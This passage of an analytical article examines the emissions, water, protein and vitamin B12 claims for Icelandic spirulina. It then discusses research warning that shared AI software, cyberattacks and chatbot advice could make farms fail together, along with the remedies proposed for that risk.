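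If the other items stayed about the same, their result implies at least 0.07 kg of emissions per kWh, compared with 0.0083 kg for the Hellisheidi station. The protein study also assumes that new plants would draw on the national grid, but it uses 0.0036 kg, a figure from Iceland's national power company. The two papers, which have several authors in common, therefore differ by a factor of about 20 on emissions from the same grid. Part of the gap may come from what each figure includes, such as building dams and power lines. The station's own figure is reasonable for the existing plant, but 4.19 kg is safer for a national expansion.

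Beef's emissions are still about 24 times the 4.19 kg for Spirulina, so the main comparison holds. Other meats are closer, at 9.87 kg for poultry and 12.31 kg for pork. Electricity from a gas-fired power station, which emits roughly 0.4 kg per kWh, would add about 22 kg of emissions per kilogram of paste, making it worse than poultry or pork. Smidt-Jensen and colleagues cite a study of European photobioreactors that found about 68 kg per kilogram of algae. According to the 2022 assessment, its result applies only to the Hellisheidi arrangement.

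The group makes a much larger carbon claim in its 2026 paper on phycocyanin, a blue food colouring that manufacturers extract from spirulina. It proposes spraying part of the leftover material on degraded Icelandic soil to stimulate plants, which would then store carbon in the ground. The group calculates that one gram of this material adds 25 kg of carbon to the soil in a year. It counts only half of that, which is still enough to give a 100-gram bag of coloured chocolates a carbon footprint of −7.64 kg.

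The field evidence is thin for such an extraordinary ratio. The researchers treated one site of about 12 hectares and compared it with one untreated site nearby. Taking nine soil samples from a site makes the estimate for that site more precise but can't separate the effect of the spray from other differences between the two sites. The researchers call the result conditional on their field data and ask for long-term trials.

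### Litres or cubic metres?

The 2022 assessment plainly gives the wrong unit for beef's water use. It reports that a kilogram of beef takes 1,451 cubic metres of fresh water and a kilogram of paste takes 8.36. The beef figure would be almost 1.5 million litres, but Poore and Nemecek's average is 1,451 litres, and the assessment's own summary puts the saving at just over 1,400 litres.

The unit for spirulina is harder to determine because the water table's heading mentions both cubic metres and litres. The paste needs nearly six times as much water as beef if the figure of 8.36 is in cubic metres, but less than 1 per cent as much if it is in litres.

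The 2026 inventory suggests that the figure of 8.36 per kilogram is in litres, not cubic metres. One unit of colouring takes about 0.57 kg of paste, which would need some 4,700 litres if the figure were in cubic metres, but the inventory lists only 37 litres of tap water for the whole process. Even if all 37 litres went into growing the spirulina, it would have used only about 65 litres per kilogram of paste. However, the 2022 assessment also gives 15 litres of waste water per kilogram, more than the 8.36 litres the plant would be using. The saving over beef is therefore probably real, but its exact size is unreliable.

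### Protein for Iceland and its neighbours

The protein study estimates how many people Iceland could supply if it built many more such plants. The model divides the available electricity by the 139.7 kWh needed to produce each kilogram of dry spirulina, then divides the result by the 36.5 kg a person would need each year. That is about 100 grams a day, containing 65 grams of protein.

| Electricity used | Terawatt-hours a year | Dry spirulina, tonnes | People supplied |
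|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of current generation | 2.9 | 20,925 | 573,000 |
| 60% of current generation | 11.7 | 83,703 | 2.3 million |
| All the power heavy industry now uses | 15.1 | 108,421 | 3.0 million |
| 82% of current generation and 33 new power stations | 33.9 | 242,366 | 6.6 million |

Iceland should have about 390,000 people in 2030. The smallest scenario would supply more than that number, and about 10 per cent of the country's current electricity generation would be enough. The largest scenario would supply Iceland and one of Denmark, Finland, Norway or Ireland, but it would take 1.7 times the electricity Iceland generates now, and 17 of the 33 new power stations did not yet have approval.

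Electricity is the only limit in the model, which assumes that the facilities can get as much land, fresh water, carbon dioxide and fertiliser as they need. This seems fair for land, since Iceland has three people per square kilometre. It is less certain for carbon dioxide, since the largest scenario would take about 436,000 tonnes a year and the study relies partly on capturing it from the air.

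The study's case for self-sufficiency is weakest on fertiliser. The existing plant uses nitrogen and phosphorus from open-pit mines, so it doesn't need the ammonia-based fertilisers whose supply the Hormuz closure has disrupted. But Iceland would presumably have to import the minerals. At the study's rates, even the smallest scenario needs about 9,000 tonnes of sodium nitrate and 26,000 tonnes of potassium phosphate a year.

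The study's nitrate figure also looks too low, at 0.44 kg of sodium nitrate per dry kilogram of spirulina. That much sodium nitrate contains about 72 grams of nitrogen, but the protein alone in a dry kilogram of spirulina contains about 104 grams.

The team acknowledges that its results are theoretical. It left out construction costs, and it expects aluminium producers to object to losing their electricity. At a British supermarket, protein from spirulina cost about £74 per kilogram, compared with £20 from lean beef mince. The team speculates that mass production could close the gap. Electricity limits how far the price can fall, though, because producing a kilogram of protein takes 215 kWh, which costs nearly $11 at 5 US cents per kWh.

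If all the spirulina in the study's largest scenario replaced beef, emissions would fall by 75.1 million tonnes a year. The study presents this as 7.3 per cent of Europe's quarterly emissions, but it is a little under 2 per cent of a full year's. The estimate also excludes any change in where aluminium is smelted. If smelters moved to countries that burn coal, part of the saving would be lost.

### Protein for everyone

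The plant's electricity use makes it possible to test the idea of a global reserve. The paste is about 70 per cent protein by dry weight, so 50 grams of protein takes about 72 grams of dry spirulina and 10 kWh. Supplying that every day to 8.2 billion people would take:

10 kWh × 365 days × 8.2 billion ≈ 30,000 terawatt-hours a year

Providing the world's protein from spirulina would use almost all of the roughly 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity the world generated in 2024. The spirulina would contain only about 210 kilocalories per person per day, a tenth of what people need.

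Even a smaller reserve, enough to replace 5 per cent of the world's protein, would take 1,500 terawatt-hours a year and nearly 180,000 plants the size of Hellisheidi. Five per cent is the lower end of the range for a global catastrophic food failure, and the plants would have to exist before the failure began. This is consistent with ALLFED's decision to leave foods grown under artificial light off its list for a global disaster.

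The lamps are the main obstacle because they use 87 per cent of the plant's electricity. If sunlight replaced them and the other equipment used as much power as before, the global total would fall to about 3,800 terawatt-hours. Most producers already use sunlight. Villaró, Morillas-España and colleagues (2022) report in *Optimisation of Operational Conditions during the Production of Arthrospira platensis* that about 90 per cent of the world's microalgae grow in raceways, shallow channels that are cheaper than closed vessels but easier to contaminate. Sunlit systems would still be vulnerable to a volcanic or nuclear winter.

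The case for local production is much better in a country like Iceland. At 10 kWh a day, one person's protein takes 3,650 kWh a year, which is 7 per cent of the roughly 55,000 kWh Iceland generates per person. It would take more than 60 per cent of the EU's supply, which is less than 6,000 kWh per person.

Spirulina grown for its iron, like chlorella, needs far less power. By the plant's laboratory analysis, 20 grams of paste contains about 6 milligrams of iron and takes 1.1 kWh to produce. Producing that much daily for 100 million people would take 40 terawatt-hours a year, twice Iceland's electricity output but a tiny share of the world's. It is less clear how much of the iron people would absorb. The 2022 assessment says it is more available to the body than iron from beef, but cites a laboratory experiment that used digestive fluids and cultured cells rather than people, and spirulina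 fortified with iron.

### Vitamin B12

Vitamin B12 is a harder test of whether spirulina can replace meat. The B12 in ordinary spirulina is mostly pseudovitamin B12, a similar molecule that humans can't use. Islam (2024), in *The consistency of vitamin B12 in marketed microalgae powders*, found that chlorella was a good source of the active vitamin and spirulina a weaker one.

Vaxa's lighting may enable spirulina to produce active vitamin B12. In *Photonic management of Spirulina (Arthrospira platensis) in scalable photobioreactors*, Tzachor, van den Oever and colleagues (2024) measured 1.64 micrograms of active B12 per 100 grams of Vaxa's spirulina, compared with 0.7 to 1.5 for beef. SciTechDaily's *Researchers Unveil Groundbreaking Sustainable Solution to Vitamin B12 Deficiency* (2026) reports that more than 98 per cent of the B12 was active and that the result held over nine months of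 cultivation. Reichman University's press release, *Study unveils sustainable solution to vitamin B12 deficiency*, described the finding as the first report of active B12 in spirulina.

Spirulina paste contains little active B12. To get the 2.4 micrograms needed each day, an adult would have to eat about 146 grams of paste, which takes 8 kWh of electricity to produce. In one scenario, Iceland grows spirulina with all the power that heavy industry now uses and produces 4,555 grams of active B12 a year. That is enough for 13.8 million children aged one to three, if each eats about 55 grams of paste a day. The vitamin is a useful extra for someone already eating spirulina for protein, but supplements and fortified cereals are a far simpler way to treat a deficiency.

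Reports of how much B12 the spirulina contains also conflict, and the difference is unexplained. *Photosynthetically Controlled Spirulina Products with Enhanced Content and/or Bioavailability* (2025), the patent application with the bakery proposal, reports about 2,000 micrograms of active B12 per 100 grams of dried powder, after subtracting the pseudovitamin. That is roughly 1,200 times the published figure. Drying the paste concentrates it by a factor of only 2.6, so water content can't explain the difference. The application also gives 2.6 micrograms for a cooked beef patty, so the published measurement would put the plant's spirulina well below beef.

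A US examiner has issued a final rejection of the application, according to Prosecution Insights, a patent-tracking site. One reason was that Berzin had already described the same growing conditions in an earlier filing. The decision was about patent law, so it doesn't settle which measurement is right.

The 2024 study was exploratory and tested the spirulina in the laboratory, not in people. A convincing human trial would recruit people short of B12 and randomly assign them to eat Vaxa's spirulina, ordinary spirulina or a standard supplement for several months. If Vaxa's product works, active B12 in the blood should rise in the people eating it, and methylmalonic acid, which builds up when cells lack the vitamin, should fall. Neither Vaxa's 2024 release nor SciTechDaily's 2026 article mentions such a trial. The patent application cites a 2020 paper reporting that people absorbed B12 well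 from Mankai, a duckweed.

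## AI as a shared point of failure in farming

The Hellisheidi plant would stop if its one power line failed, but other farms would carry on. Tzachor worries that many farms could come to depend on the same artificial intelligence (AI) software and fail together. He was more hopeful at first, and one of his projects at CSER, in partnership with the agricultural research consortium CGIAR, studied AI as a way to protect food supplies.

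Tzachor (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Supply Chain Risk Management*, surveyed 72 CGIAR scientists about wheat, maize, rice and soybean. They scored eight stages of the supply chain, from seed production to consumption, on how vulnerable each would be over the next ten years and how easily it could adopt AI, using scales from 1 to 100. The farming stage scored 76 for vulnerability in developing countries and 64 in North America. But the average score for ease of adopting AI was 37 in developing countries and 63 in North America. Tzachor concluded that AI would be hardest to introduce where people needed it most.

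The scores are opinions from people who all worked on big data in agriculture. "Developing countries" meant parts of Asia and South America, so the survey left out Africa. It also had no question about whether AI would add risks of its own.

Others have since taken up the idea that AI can protect food systems. Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues (2026) write in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security* that AI is already improving the data and forecasts used for early warnings of food crises, but that careless use could lead to serious errors.

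### The 2022 warning

Tzachor examined the risks of AI in a 2022 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. He wrote it with Medha Devare and Brian King of CGIAR and Shahar Avin and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER, and the five contributed equally to the text.

Some of the risks come from data. Over decades, researchers have collected far more data on wheat, rice and maize than on cassava, sorghum and quinoa, which matter more to many of the poorest farmers. Datasets also neglect Indigenous methods such as growing crops among trees. A model trained on such data may give these farmers poor advice, and they may stop trusting digital advice altogether.

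Other risks come from what developers set a model to maximise. A system designed only to maximise yield may recommend so much fertiliser or pesticide that it damages soil, water and wildlife. It may also fail to account for who does the work, including about 98 million children in farming, fishing, forestry and livestock. Of the world's roughly 570 million farms, 475 million are small. The team expected many small farmers to miss out on AI because of poor internet access, or to become locked into proprietary systems they didn't fully understand.

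The remaining risks come from using AI at scale. Large commercial farms adopt new technology first because they have the capital, and because a small gain per hectare is worth more over a large area. The team expected these farms to rely on a few machine-learning platforms, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch. Many of these farms also grow monocultures, in which one genetic variety covers a large area. If the same algorithms irrigate, fertilise and inspect all these fields, a faulty model could over-fertilise them all at once, damage the soil's microbes and cause widespread crop failure. An attacker could do similar harm by interfering with self-driving tractors or automatic sprayers.

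Uniformity makes a shared AI model dangerous. When thousands of farmers make their own decisions, some use too much fertiliser and others too little, so their mistakes partly cancel out. If they all follow one model, they all err in the same direction, and genetically uniform crops respond to the error in much the same way.

The team also compared the risk from farm AI to a "flash crash". On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could intervene. Unlike a shared error, this kind of failure can happen even when each program works as designed, because it results from how the programs interact.

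The comparison fits automated ordering, pricing and transport better than it fits fields. Maize takes months to grow and farmers fertilise it only a few times a season, so people often have time to notice a problem. But share prices can recover in minutes, while a crop sprayed with the wrong herbicide may be lost for the year.

### The same argument as for crops and trade

Tzachor (2020) had already applied this reasoning to the whole food system in *Famine Dynamics*, calling society's dependence on a limited number of crops, exporting countries and trade routes "decisive and perilous". In the AI paper, the dependence is on software platforms. Each platform attracts many users because it is convenient, so its failure affects them all.

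But the AI argument has no equivalent of the hunger spiral, in which crop failure causes unrest that leads to more crop failure. A mistake in a fertiliser model doesn't make the next mistake more likely, and engineers could correct it before the next season. Lasting damage to soil would be the main exception.

Neither work estimates how likely any of this is. *Famine Dynamics* describes itself as an account of plausible events, and the AI paper has no probabilities either. It is possible, though, to work out roughly how large a failure would have to be. If one system managed half the cropland in the United States, which grows about a fifth of the world's crop calories, and an error halved the harvest on that land, the world would lose 5 per cent of the total:

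0.20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

That is about as large as the 1988 drought shock and the low end of the GCFF range, though the loss might last only one season. Too much fertiliser would rarely halve a harvest, though a badly mistimed herbicide might. Farms that miss out on AI would also avoid its errors, but this would protect the food supply only to a limited extent, because big commercial farms grow much of the grain that countries trade.

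### Better examples than the paper's own

The paper's main real-world examples are two ransomware attacks from 2021, in which criminals locked a company's computer systems and demanded payment. One hit JBS, the world's largest meat processor, and the other hit NEW Cooperative, which provides feed grain for 11 million farm animals in the United States. The attacks show that an attack on computers can interrupt food production, but neither involved a failure of AI. Tzachor and his co-authors wrote only that the JBS attack foreshadowed the risks of bringing digital technology into food supply chains.

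TensorFlow and PyTorch are also poor examples of a central point of failure, because developers download these free software libraries and run them on their own computers or rented servers. If the organisations that maintain the libraries went offline, farm software built with them would keep working. A new version could still spread a bug or malicious code, but developers update at different times. By contrast, an outage at a cloud service that directs farm machinery could affect all its users at once.

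In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world, and some shops couldn't sell food. Bridle, Smith and colleagues mention the outage in *Potential Pathways and Solutions to Acute Food System Crisis in the UK*. The software ran on customers' own machines, but CrowdStrike updated them all at about the same time. Automatic updates can therefore create a central point of failure even when the software is spread across millions of computers.

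The other case is a 2024 solar storm that disrupted satellite positioning on many American farms at once, during planting and without any attacker. Farmers could wait or steer their own tractors, and the United States still had a record maize yield that year.

### Attacks on food companies since 2025

Ransomware attacks have become routine in the food industry. According to the trade publication Food Ingredients First, the security firm Dragos counted 75 ransomware incidents at food and drink manufacturers in the first quarter of 2025, or 16 per cent of all incidents in manufacturing. That June, an attack forced United Natural Foods, the main distributor for Whole Foods, to shut down electronic ordering and invoicing across its network. In September, an attack cost the Japanese brewer Asahi an estimated ¥5 billion ($31.4 million) in lost revenue. According to *205 Ransomware Attacks on Food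 Supply Chains in 2026*, a blog post by the vendor Veridian, Coca-Cola suspended all US production at its dairy business Fairlife in 2026, while Fairlife's Canadian operations stayed open.

In June 2026, a cyberattack on the Australian company Mackay Sugar disrupted harvesting, cane delivery and milling, according to ThaiCERT's *Mackay Sugar, Major Australian Sugar Producer, Reports Cyberattack Affecting Operations*. Sugar cane deteriorates soon after cutting, so growers can't keep harvesting while the mills are shut. On 12 June the company restarted one mill by hand, using cane that growers had cut before the attack.

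These cases are good evidence that food companies depend on vulnerable computer systems, but they only weakly support the argument about farm AI, because each hit a single company and the wider food supply coped. Futurism reports that Mohammed Alzuhair, a doctoral candidate at Durham University, attributes the growing number of grocery failures to AI's spread through the food network. But the incidents Futurism lists, at JBS, United Natural Foods and the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize, are conventional cyberattacks.

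A hostile government could be more dangerous than a criminal gang because it might attack many companies at once and not want a ransom. In *Food Security and Cyber Warfare*, Jones considers whether food could become a target of such attacks.

### What British experts fear

The study by Bridle's team, published in January 2026, provides the strongest support for treating a cyberattack as a serious risk to food supply. The researchers consulted 31 experts on the British food system through interviews, surveys and two workshops. The experts chose a cyberattack, extreme weather and a new international conflict as three possible triggers for an acute food crisis.

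In their cyberattack scenario, shops can't take payments, employers can't pay wages, or lorry drivers don't know where to go. Britain's shops depend on frequent deliveries, so disruption leaves fresh food spoiling in some places while shops elsewhere run out. Prices rise and people buy more than they need. If they also distrust the government, fear and hunger could lead to violence.

Bridle and colleagues acknowledge that none of the workshop participants specialised in cyberattacks. The participants' judgement is therefore more reliable on what would happen to food after an attack than on how likely one is. The study also isn't entirely independent of Tzachor's circle, since one of its many authors, S. J. Beard, works at CSER.

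The experts' priorities give little support to Tzachor's other proposals. Their top 20 measures included securing Britain's physical and digital infrastructure, but not decentralising the food system, investing in controlled-environment farming or growing more of the country's own food. Bridle's team suggests that doubts about cost or scale may explain why high-tech farming ranked low. The experts also favoured diversifying supply chains, which would reduce dependence on any one supplier without requiring each town to feed itself.

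### What kind of AI risk this is

Tzachor is concerned about misuse, accidents and dependence. A simple program with a bad sensor would be enough to cause the kind of harm the 2022 paper describes, without any AI seeking power or resisting human control.

In its press release, the University of Cambridge made the warning more dramatic by asking readers to imagine a hacker disrupting a vast, fully automated wheat field. Tzachor added that "so far no-one seems to have asked" whether deploying agricultural AI quickly carries risks. That was an exaggeration, since the paper cites earlier research on cyberattacks against smart farms.

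AI has a similarly uncertain place in the work on GCFFs. ALLFED's summary mentions it as a possible cause, but the abstract by Wescombe and colleagues doesn't include it in the list of triggers. ALLFED explains elsewhere that cyberattacks on infrastructure are a growing risk as AI becomes more powerful. An attacker using AI could cut off electricity to a farm that doesn't use AI at all.

### Chatbots as farm advisers

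Language models are a better example of a shared point of failure than software libraries, because a company can run one model for millions of people and change its answers for all of them with a single update. Farmers began asking ChatGPT for advice soon after its release, partly because human advisers are scarce. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) reports more than 1,000 farmers per adviser in many developing regions.

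In *Large language models and agricultural extension services*, Tzachor, Devare and colleagues (2023) tested GPT on questions from Nigerian cassava farmers. Extension services are the advisers who bring research to farms. The team saw promise in GPT's ability to simplify science and tailor advice to a particular farm, but also found shortcomings.

Its members have described those shortcomings very differently. Reichman University's press release, *GPT's inaccuracies in agriculture could lead to crop losses and food crises* (2024), states that ChatGPT got the timing of herbicide wrong, and that following its advice would damage crops and cause food crises. Three of Tzachor's co-authors, Koo, Devare and King, were much milder. In *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?*, they wrote that the answers on weed control were "not technically inaccurate, but not particularly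 helpful". Some were too general, and others recommended materials that poor farmers might not be able to afford.

Both descriptions could be true, but of different answers. Even so, bad advice would cause a food crisis only if a great many farmers followed it, and the test didn't measure how many would. Tzachor makes a broader and stronger complaint in the press release, that nobody oversees how farmers use these models, checks whether they suit local conditions or takes responsibility for the consequences.

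It also matters what the chatbot replaces. Ibrahim, Senthilkumar and Saito (2024), in *Evaluating responses by ChatGPT to farmers’ questions on irrigated lowland rice cultivation*, put 32 questions from Nigerian rice farmers to ChatGPT and six human advisers. Four evaluators generally rated the chatbot's answers higher. Language models had already answered 93 per cent of questions correctly on a US certification exam for crop advisers, according to *Large language models can help boost food production*. But a good exam score in a country with plentiful farm data may be a poor guide to how well a model can advise on cassava in Nigeria. The 2022 paper described this problem with data.

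The models in the 2023 cassava test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations old. Current models may well avoid their mistakes, but developers still need to check whether they do. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports that teams building these services struggle to tell which model works best, and describes a shared set of questions and answers for testing the models.

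Specialised AI services for farmers are still small. FarmerChat, run by the non-profit Digital Green, reached more than 165,000 farmers in four countries in the year to March 2025, according to IFPRI. That is equal to about 0.03 per cent of the number of farms worldwide. Many more farmers may use general chatbots, and different apps can rely on the same underlying model, so counting apps would understate how many farmers depend on the same model.

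### The proposed remedies

The 2022 paper recommends several ways to reduce the risks.

| Remedy | How it would work | Example in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Data cooperatives | Farmers own the platform that stores their data and decide who can use it | Ag Data Coalition, United States |
| Responsible innovation | Ecologists, anthropologists, ethicists and farmers help design AI systems | A government farm-AI hackathon in India |
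| Digital sandboxes | Developers test AI and machines at supervised, low-risk sites | Hands Free Hectare, an automated farming project in Britain |
| Staged release | Systems move from sandboxes to wider use in steps | None |
| Moratoria | Governments pause high-risk systems while experts assess them | None |

Governments could set aside public farmland as sandboxes, where friendly hackers could look for weaknesses. Developers would share anonymised records of failures so that others could learn from them. The team also warned that these precautions shouldn't stifle innovation, which is a real concern where a farmer's alternative to a flawed chatbot is no adviser. It suggested temporary exemptions from regulation to allow trials of new methods in the sandboxes.

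Most of these measures are better at finding a bad system than at preventing a shared failure. A sandbox can show that a sprayer damages one field, but not what happens when 100,000 farms receive the same faulty update. A data cooperative gives farmers more control over their information, but its members may all use the same model. Staged release helps more. If a supplier sends an update to 1 per cent of farms and waits, a mistake that shows up quickly harms only those farms. Slow damage to soil, however, could go unnoticed for years.

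The paper doesn't propose limiting how many farms can depend on one supplier or requiring a manual alternative. Mackay Sugar's partial restart shows why the second measure would be useful. An article from The Conversation, republished by SciTechDaily, recommends training staff to override food-supply systems and holding regular drills.

The cooperatives and test sites in the table already existed when the paper came out, so they aren't evidence of its influence. No government is known to have adopted its proposal for moratoria. The advice to keep human experts involved has had more effect. *Retrieval-grounded multilingual LLM assistance for island smallholder farmers* credits Tzachor's language-model study and another study with informing the design of a chatbot that draws on local data and whose content a local organisation controls.

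*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and Ofori, 2026) describes a pest-control adviser in Ghana that combines a language model with expert supervision. The researchers weigh the experts' workload against safety, usefulness and speed. That workload matters because the shortage of experts is the reason for using a chatbot. They surveyed 30 extension officers and 36 farmers about the system. To find out whether it protects harvests, researchers would need to compare crop losses on farms that use it with losses on similar farms that don't.
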